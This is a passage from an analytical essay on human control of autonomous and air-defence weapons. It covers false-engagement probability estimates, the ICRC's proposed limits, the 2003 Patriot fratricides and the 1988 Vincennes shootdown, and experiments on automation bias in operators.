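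If one vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours (*r* = 0.5) and the weapon wrongly engages one vehicle in fifty (*q* = 0.02), then in a 10-minute search of 4 square kilometres a third of a vehicle enters on average, and the chance of a false engagement is about 0.7 per cent. If the same weapon searches 100 square kilometres of the same countryside for six hours, 300 vehicles enter on average, the expected number of false engagements is six, and the chance of at least one is about 99.8 per cent.

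| Search | *r* | *q* | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² for 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 4 km² for 10 minutes | 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 4 km² for 10 minutes | 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 0.5 | 0.02 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 26% |

The officer can set *A* and *T* but has to find out the traffic rate *r* and the error rate *q*. The traffic rate is information about the context. On a market day, or when people are fleeing the fighting, *r* might be ten times higher, and an officer who relies on an ordinary day's count will underestimate the danger by about the same factor. The error rate is information about the weapon in that context. The manufacturer may have measured it in a desert with no tractors, or before the enemy began to paint stripes. If the officer is wrong about both rates,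 the risk from the short search can be about 50%.

To make the long search as safe as the short one, better software would have to reduce *q* from one in 50 to about one in 45,000. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate, engineers would need roughly 135,000 trials without a mistake, in conditions similar to those where the army uses the weapon.

The formula makes assumptions that an officer would need to consider. It assumes that no vehicles were in the area at the start, because it counts only those that enter during the search. Recent footage could confirm this for 4 square kilometres, but confirming it for 100 would be much harder. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the software takes one ambulance for a tank, it will probably do the same with the next, so mistakes may be concentrated in a few terrible missions.

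The formula's figure of 99.8 per cent also assumes a weapon, or a group of them, that can keep striking. An aircraft with only one warhead may use it on a real tank first. If real and false targets set off attacks equally often, the chance that its single strike hits a civilian vehicle in the long search is about 50 per cent. Neither figure includes harm to people standing beside a genuine target, which the officer has to estimate separately.

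An officer who has just filmed the smaller area, and has reliable figures for traffic and errors, can expect a false engagement about once in 150 such missions. This would probably satisfy Article 36, because the officer can weigh the risk against the value of the target, and the law does not forbid every attack with some chance of error. ICRAC would also require the officer to notice and respond to changes during the ten minutes. A second drone with a camera and a working link to the weapon could make this possible over 4 square kilometres. Without them, the mission fails ICRAC's standard despite the low risk.

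The long search is likely to fail Article 36's standard because few officers could know how traffic will vary over 100 square kilometres for six hours. If an officer did know, the information would be adequate for a legal judgement, but that judgement could only be that the weapon should not be launched, since it would be expected to attack six civilian vehicles if it could keep striking. ICRAC's standard would require people to watch the whole area. Even if they noticed and stopped nine in ten of these mistaken attacks, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that at least one got through. A smaller search would make this mission acceptable, but more awareness would do so only if the supervisors were almost perfect.

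### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC (2021) recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons in ways that reduce what the user has to find out. These include limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use the weapons. The ICRC explained that limits on space, time and scale help users to have "the necessary situational awareness to anticipate the effects of an attack". Article 36 had also argued that a larger area and a longer search mean less control.

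The ICRC suggested limiting the types of target to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars or warships. A lorry's legal status can change between launch and strike if soldiers stop using it and a farmer takes it back. Two identical lorries in the same area can also differ in status. Sensors cannot detect this from the lorries' shape, so *q* for lorries may be high even if the software recognises them perfectly. A warship is much less likely to become civilian while the weapon is in flight.

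Limits on duration and area reduce *T* and *A*. A limit on scale, meaning the number of strikes, keeps the weapon from destroying a whole convoy because of one bad profile, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. Restricting the weapon to situations without civilians brings *r* close to zero. The ICRC's examples were the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, and places from which an army can legitimately exclude civilians, for instance by fencing a military compound. In such a place, the user mainly needs to know that civilians are being kept out.

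According to the ICRC, armed forces already observed most of these limits in 2021. Most of their autonomous weapons operated autonomously only for short periods, many were fixed in place, and the ICRC knew of none in use against people, apart from landmines. If the reports from Ukraine are correct, armed forces have since tested weapons outside several of these limits.

The ICRC thinks supervision is still necessary when limits are in place. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three things a supervisor needs in order to intervene: situational awareness, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls. If one is missing, the other two are no use. The pilot in the test near Kyiv could see the car, but would have had at most 18 seconds to change his mind. A person watching the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on a security camera might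 have had awareness and time, but could not have reached a drone without an antenna.

The same paper distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in particular circumstances. A weapon that made one mistake per thousand vehicles in trials might be called reliable, but its user could not predict what it would do on a road full of unfamiliar farm machinery. The ICRC therefore argued that limits on the task, place and time can make the outcome more predictable. It doubted that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

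In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina explained that an army can combine controls on the weapon's settings, the environment in which it operates, and the way people supervise it. She insisted that human decisions made earlier, such as during design, cannot substitute for the user's control during a specific attack. The ICRC's position therefore falls between the two standards. It would limit the area to one that someone can understand, as Article 36 would, but it also wants someone to be able to stop the weapon, as ICRAC does.

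### The objection about military value

One objection is that these limits remove the reasons for having the weapon. The ICRC listed the benefits that supporters claim: attacking faster, denying the enemy an area without posting soldiers to watch it, operating when the enemy jams communications, and using more weapons per operator. A Harpy that may search only a small area for ten minutes is of little use against a mobile radar whose position nobody knows. If the Harpy also needs a communications link, jamming may make it useless.

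Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, made the argument more forcefully to NPR. He said that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds while human control can take minutes, hours or days. He argued that a defeated Ukraine would have no chance to debate the ethics of AI.

Azhnyuk's own drone resists jamming at the end of its flight, but a person still selects the target. Much of Ukraine's benefit from AI guidance appears to come from drones like this, so a rule about weapons that find their own targets would not affect that benefit. The rule would affect the middle-strike drones more, at least if nobody confirms their targets.

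Supporters also argue that autonomy makes attacks more precise. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. The ICRC replied that the right comparison is between people who choose the target and people who use a weapon without choosing it. The second group knows less about what the weapon will strike, and when and where. An army can use the same software to guide a weapon more accurately to a chosen target. This reply works where the alternative is a precision-guided missile, but is weaker where the realistic alternative is an artillery barrage over the same fields.

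An army might try to keep the value of a long search by dividing it into many short ones. Nine hundred searches of 4 square kilometres for ten minutes cover as much area and time as one search of 100 square kilometres for six hours. If the officer launches all 900 without checking the area again, the chance of at least one mistake is still 99.8 per cent. Shorter searches reduce the total danger only if the officer uses the pauses between them to get new information and skips the places where civilians have appeared.

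That takes reconnaissance, staff and time, and some targets will escape. The ICRC's limits therefore make fighting harder, most of all for an army that is short of people and facing heavy jamming. The law of war already does this when it requires an attacker to verify a target that may drive away in the meantime. Azhnyuk's argument shows why a country fighting for survival would be reluctant to accept tighter limits than its enemy, but a long search remains just as dangerous for people driving through the area.

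## Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988: crews who misread what their systems showed

Unlike the crew of a Harpy, the crew of an air-defence system can watch the target approach on a screen, but they may have less than a minute to work out what it is. In March and April 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot system shot down two allied aircraft over Kuwait and Iraq. The cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

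A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Kevin Main and David Williams respectively.

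The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the RAF board of inquiry's account of the minutes before the launch. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions much as the Harpy does. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

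Patriot's computer had assigned the symbol based on the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault, but the Patriot crew could not tell this from their screen. The Tornado's own crew did not know either. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board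 thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

The crew's training contributed to the mistake. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

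US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, and most of the others concerned decisions people made before the Tornado took off.

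### The F/A-18

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how a safeguard that commanders introduced after this accident contributed to the next one. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to examine both shootdowns. He writes that commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

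On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the ballistic missile's supposed position, it switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

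Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

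The two accounts differ on whether the operators were tracking the aircraft or a phantom, and whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley knew the system and the Army's inquiry well, and his account, unlike the summary, explains the error. But only the summary identifies the danger that two batteries with the same software can make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

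The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary did not explain how.

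The shootdowns happened in 2003, but Sharkey dated them to 2004, when the inquiries published their findings. He was right that three people died. His explanation that the crews had too little time to veto an attack fits neither case well. In the British account, the first crew launched the missile themselves. In Hawley's account of the second shootdown, the tactical director did not realise that his order would start an attack, so he had no reason to veto one.

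### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot operates lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues found early on that Patriot's software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases, and when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

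In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for manual control. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the system and afterward reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

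The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that trust was also dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. During the 30 days of fighting it examined, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. An operator who knew this would hesitate before trusting a missile symbol, even if the software classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

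The crews may also have overlooked information they did have. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air-defence chief, complained of an apparent "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed. Vane had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Even so, the official findings suggest that missing information was the main problem. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to the wider air picture, and the tactical director apparently was not aware of the state of his own weapons.

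### The airliner that was climbing

The crew of the Vincennes had the crucial information in front of them. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people on board. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which combines a long-range radar with computers and displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives this sequence:

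| Time (GMT) | What the airliner was doing | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | At 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Detected it on radar |
| 06:50 | Approaching, about 40 miles away | Reported it as an F-14 and continued radio warnings |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held his fire |
| About 06:54 | Climbing through 12,000 feet | An operator reported that it was descending |
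| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | At 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit it |

The crew misidentified the airliner partly because an operator briefly picked up an identification code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system picked up only the code the control tower had assigned to the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's operations room challenged the identification.

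The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously rejects data that do not fit that belief. In Endsley's terms, he misperceived the aircraft's movement because he had misunderstood what it was.

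Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached that belief independently. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show an aircraft's altitude. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in a post whose holder should have checked the reports.

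The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this fact alone would have settled the matter. An aircraft above 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one had not answered any warning. But General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

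Rogers's earlier conduct somewhat supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to confirm the threat. He might therefore have waited a little longer if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing.

### What the two standards would have required

Under Article 36's standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed to know two things about their weapon and its surroundings. A descending jet could match the profile of an anti-radiation missile if its transponder failed, and many friendly aircraft would be landing nearby. That knowledge would have given the crew good reason to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. But they would also have had to accept the risk that the target was a real missile a minute away.

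ICRAC's standard would have required a current picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery did not have one, so the standard would have ruled out this attack and the Tornado would have survived. But the Defense Science Board found that the American air-defence network as a whole lacked the links needed to share and combine such information. Strictly requiring full awareness might therefore have kept many other batteries from firing as well, including at the ballistic missiles they were there to stop.

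The F/A-18 case supports Article 36's separate requirement to understand the weapon. If Hawley is right, the tactical director needed to know that "ready" meant "fire" in the current mode. He could not have learned that from full awareness of the target area. An accurate picture of the sky would have shown him that there was no ballistic missile, but his equipment gave him a false picture, and he had no obvious way to tell.

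The second shootdown also undermines ICRAC's reliance on being able to abort an attack. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and the Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort this one. But that ability does not help much if the person in charge still believes the target is a threat.

Horowitz and Scharre's definition requires operators to "have" sufficient information, which is ambiguous in the case of the Vincennes. The correct altitude was on the crew's consoles, but Rogers, who made the decision, did not know it. Whether they "had" it depends on whether displaying the information is enough or the person making the decision must know it. Only the second reading fits Horowitz and Scharre's other requirement, that the decision be informed. Moyes's phrase "cognitive clarity" avoids the ambiguity.

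ICRAC's word "awareness" describes the failure on the Vincennes better than "information" does. But Rogers could not have used the standard to discover his mistake, because someone who is confidently wrong about an aircraft's altitude feels just as aware as someone who is right. ICRAC also demands time to deliberate. Rogers had less than a minute for the final decision, so that requirement might have stopped him from firing, but it would equally have stopped him from firing at a real F-14.

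Either standard would have helped more if the Navy had turned it into a procedure. Crowe argued that a captain must rely on his crew because nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat, but he also wrote that a senior air-defence officer should confirm important reports, particularly those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Under this rule, the adviser would have had to look at his console before passing on the report of a descent. That check would have taken seconds and let the captain rely on his crew without trusting them blindly.

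### What the inquiries changed

After Flight 655 was shot down, Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist suggested studying how stress affects crews, and said he would correct guidance that labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action. Crist had censured one person but was told to withdraw the censure, according to a memorandum in another copy of the investigation, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

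The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry's findings wanted every aircraft to test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence was putting the recommendations into effect by May 2004. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in exercises long before the war. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot's operators.

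The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley complained in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still left the job before they mastered it. In tests of new software, crews were still making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

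The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, when they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that they had identified as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy released the findings of its investigation almost a year later (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

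### When a missile leaves no time to check

Defenders of automatic modes can reply that fuller awareness is impossible when a missile is about to hit. Hawley largely agrees, because the steps in intercepting a ballistic missile are too fast and complex for people to take a direct part. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force prohibited Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since permission would often have come too late, but there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

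This argument is no excuse for ignorance that somebody could have corrected earlier. Before the invasion, the Army could have found out which friendly flight profiles its software would confuse with missiles. It already had evidence from exercises that the identification system often failed. Planners could have expected some transponders to fail among thousands of flights, even though nobody could have known that this Tornado's would. Commanders need to know these things before they switch the system to automatic if there will be no time to learn them during an attack.

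The same reply applies to part of what went wrong on the Vincennes, although there Rogers himself decided to fire. The Navy could have discovered in exercises that officers needed to see an aircraft's altitude on the large screen. It could also have had crews practise checking a late report against the console. Neither measure would have required the crew to have more time on the day.

Preparation has limits because conditions may change after a commander turns on the automatic mode. A battery may lose its data link, or a quiet sector may fill with returning aircraft. Crews therefore need to know which changes should make them switch back to manual control. ICRAC's exception for automatic defences assumed predictable, relatively uncluttered surroundings, but the skies over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003 were unpredictable and crowded.

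A commander might try to reduce the danger by allowing automatic fire only at tracks that no aircraft could fly, such as the steep path of a ballistic missile. This could have protected the Tornado, which the computer had classified as a different kind of missile. On Hawley's account, it would not have protected the F/A-18, because the false track looked like that of a ballistic missile. The commander would also have needed to know what the interceptor might do if no missile was there when it arrived.

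## Experiments with operators: does more information produce better decisions?

So many things went wrong in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns that it is hard to tell how much better a well-informed crew would have done. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as whether a computer gives advice or whether the advice is right. Few have asked how much information is enough. They have more often tested whether people use the evidence they have when a computer contradicts it.

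### The Tomahawk experiment

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. With as many as 128 missiles in a strike, a controller might have to decide quickly which one to divert to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend a missile.

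The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. The students worked on paper, with a table showing which missiles could still reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each. Every student did one scenario with the plain table and one with symbols ranking three possible missiles. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because they had a piece of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

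The students decided much faster with the recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Students who received a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). If it made no difference whether the recommendation was correct, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 40 experiments.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because Cummings and Guerlain showed the numbers of right and wrong answers only as bars in a chart. Their statistical test is meant for pairs of answers from the same person, but each student saw only one set of recommendations, so it is unclear what they compared. A scenario with conflicting intelligence may also be harder with or without a computer. Cummings and Guerlain wrote that the test did not establish cause and effect.

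ICRAC's guidelines rely on this research to reject Level 3 control, in which a program selects a target and a person approves it. Sharkey cites a later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), for what appears to be the same experiment. However, the students were choosing from a ranked list of missiles to use on a target that somebody else had assigned. This is closer to Sharkey's Level 2, which he thought could be acceptable. The experiment supports his warning about ranked lists better than his rejection of Level 3.

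In their next design, Cummings and Guerlain would have the computer rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, since searching through 128 missiles would overwhelm a controller, but not recommend one of the rest. They cited an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who got no advice, those who got accurate advice did better and those who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid show the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless it is perfectly reliable.

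### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz, who with Scharre had compared the two standards in 2015, later ran a much larger experiment with Lauren Kahn. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they recruited 9,016 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities.

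Participants had to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten rounds, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested and trained.

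In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. The researchers explain this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The figures include people who rightly accepted good advice, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

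Describing the AI adviser as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. The description mattered more to people who had answered every practice question correctly. They changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Article 36 wants users to understand the technology they use, but most of these participants hardly reacted when told that a system was still in testing.

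They may have had little reason to react. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice questions right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice that might be better than a guess.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

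| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate the problem. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about one time in twelve and the civilians nearly one time in five.

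This encouraging result is the best evidence here about people who will command soldiers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they took part three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. But fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

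The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they did not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting a well-tested system more makes sense only if the people who describe the testing are honest and the tests resemble the battlefield.

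Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good. If about half of the advice was correct, as the random design implies, both groups failed to follow correct advice in more than four-fifths of cases. The interpretation is doubtful because that count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

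### When accepting advice makes sense

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference in two simulations of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

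In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67 per cent of their answers in such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. When it happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

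These participants had no image to check, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. They were more likely to defer when they were unsure of their own memory, which can be sensible. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers.

Whether it makes sense for a person to give way to an adviser depends on how often each is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]. This is more than half whenever *a* is greater than *p*.

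In the laboratory experiment, the participants' own accuracy (*p*) was about 0.72 and the robot's (*a*) was 0.5, so the robot was right in only 28 per cent of disagreements. With an accuracy of 0.9, it would have been right in 78 per cent of them, and deferring to it as often would have improved the results. An operator therefore needs to know both the system's error rate in the present conditions and their own.

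Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, displaying each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

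The system made people more accurate at every speed, and it helped most when they had only two seconds. This is good evidence for using a reliable aid when there is no time for a careful look. But people with the aid were less accurate on average than the system alone, so they would generally have done better by accepting all its answers. When the system was wrong, it made people less accurate, and they struggled to correct it. Checking was harder because the photographs had disappeared by the time people saw its answer. Hua and colleagues included only two system errors at each speed, too few to show much about how well any one person catches them.

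If a system is usually better than its supervisor, a supervisor who often overrules it will cause mistakes as well as prevent them. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) reports that people and AI gain most from working together on complex, uncertain tasks where they make different mistakes. A supervisor who looks at the same blurred image as the software may well make the same mistake. A report from a patrol near the road might help more than a second aerial camera, even if it contains far less data.

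### How researchers measure awareness

These experimenters recorded what people decided, how confident they were or how long they took, but none measured situational awareness itself. A person can choose correctly by luck, or understand a situation well and still decide poorly.

Endsley developed the best-known direct method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers stop a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulation's own record. For a simulated attack on the officer's road, they might ask:

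- where the vehicles are (perception)
- which of them are military (comprehension)
- which will reach the village in the next ten minutes (projection)

This method would probably have detected the mistake of the petty officer on the Vincennes who believed that a climbing airliner was descending. A questionnaire on which operators rate their own awareness would have missed it, because he would have rated his highly.

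Freezing the simulation interrupts the work. It also tests memory, so an operator who knows where to look up an altitude but does not remember it gets no credit. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and measure how quickly operators can answer. Both methods require researchers to decide which facts matter, so an operator who answers every question correctly has shown awareness only of what they asked about. ICRAC's requirement of "full" awareness has the same problem, since somebody must decide what is relevant to an attack.

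### Supplying information and using it

These experiments give little support to the idea that adding data is enough, though they do not show that people decide better with less information. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, warn in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that the amount or complexity of information may exceed what a person can process. They think people may then have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where and when the system operates. If ICRAC's standard led an army to show one commander ten live pictures, the commander might understand the road less well than with two.

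The Tomahawk experiment is more of a problem for Article 36. The students who received the wrong recommendation also had the intelligence that contradicted it, but some of them apparently did not use that intelligence. An inspector who checked only what information the students had would have called it adequate.

Explanations may not solve the problem either. ICRAC's Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted machines to explain their suggestions. But according to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make people check the advice independently. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. But their own participants had committed to an answer first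 and still gave way in most disagreements.

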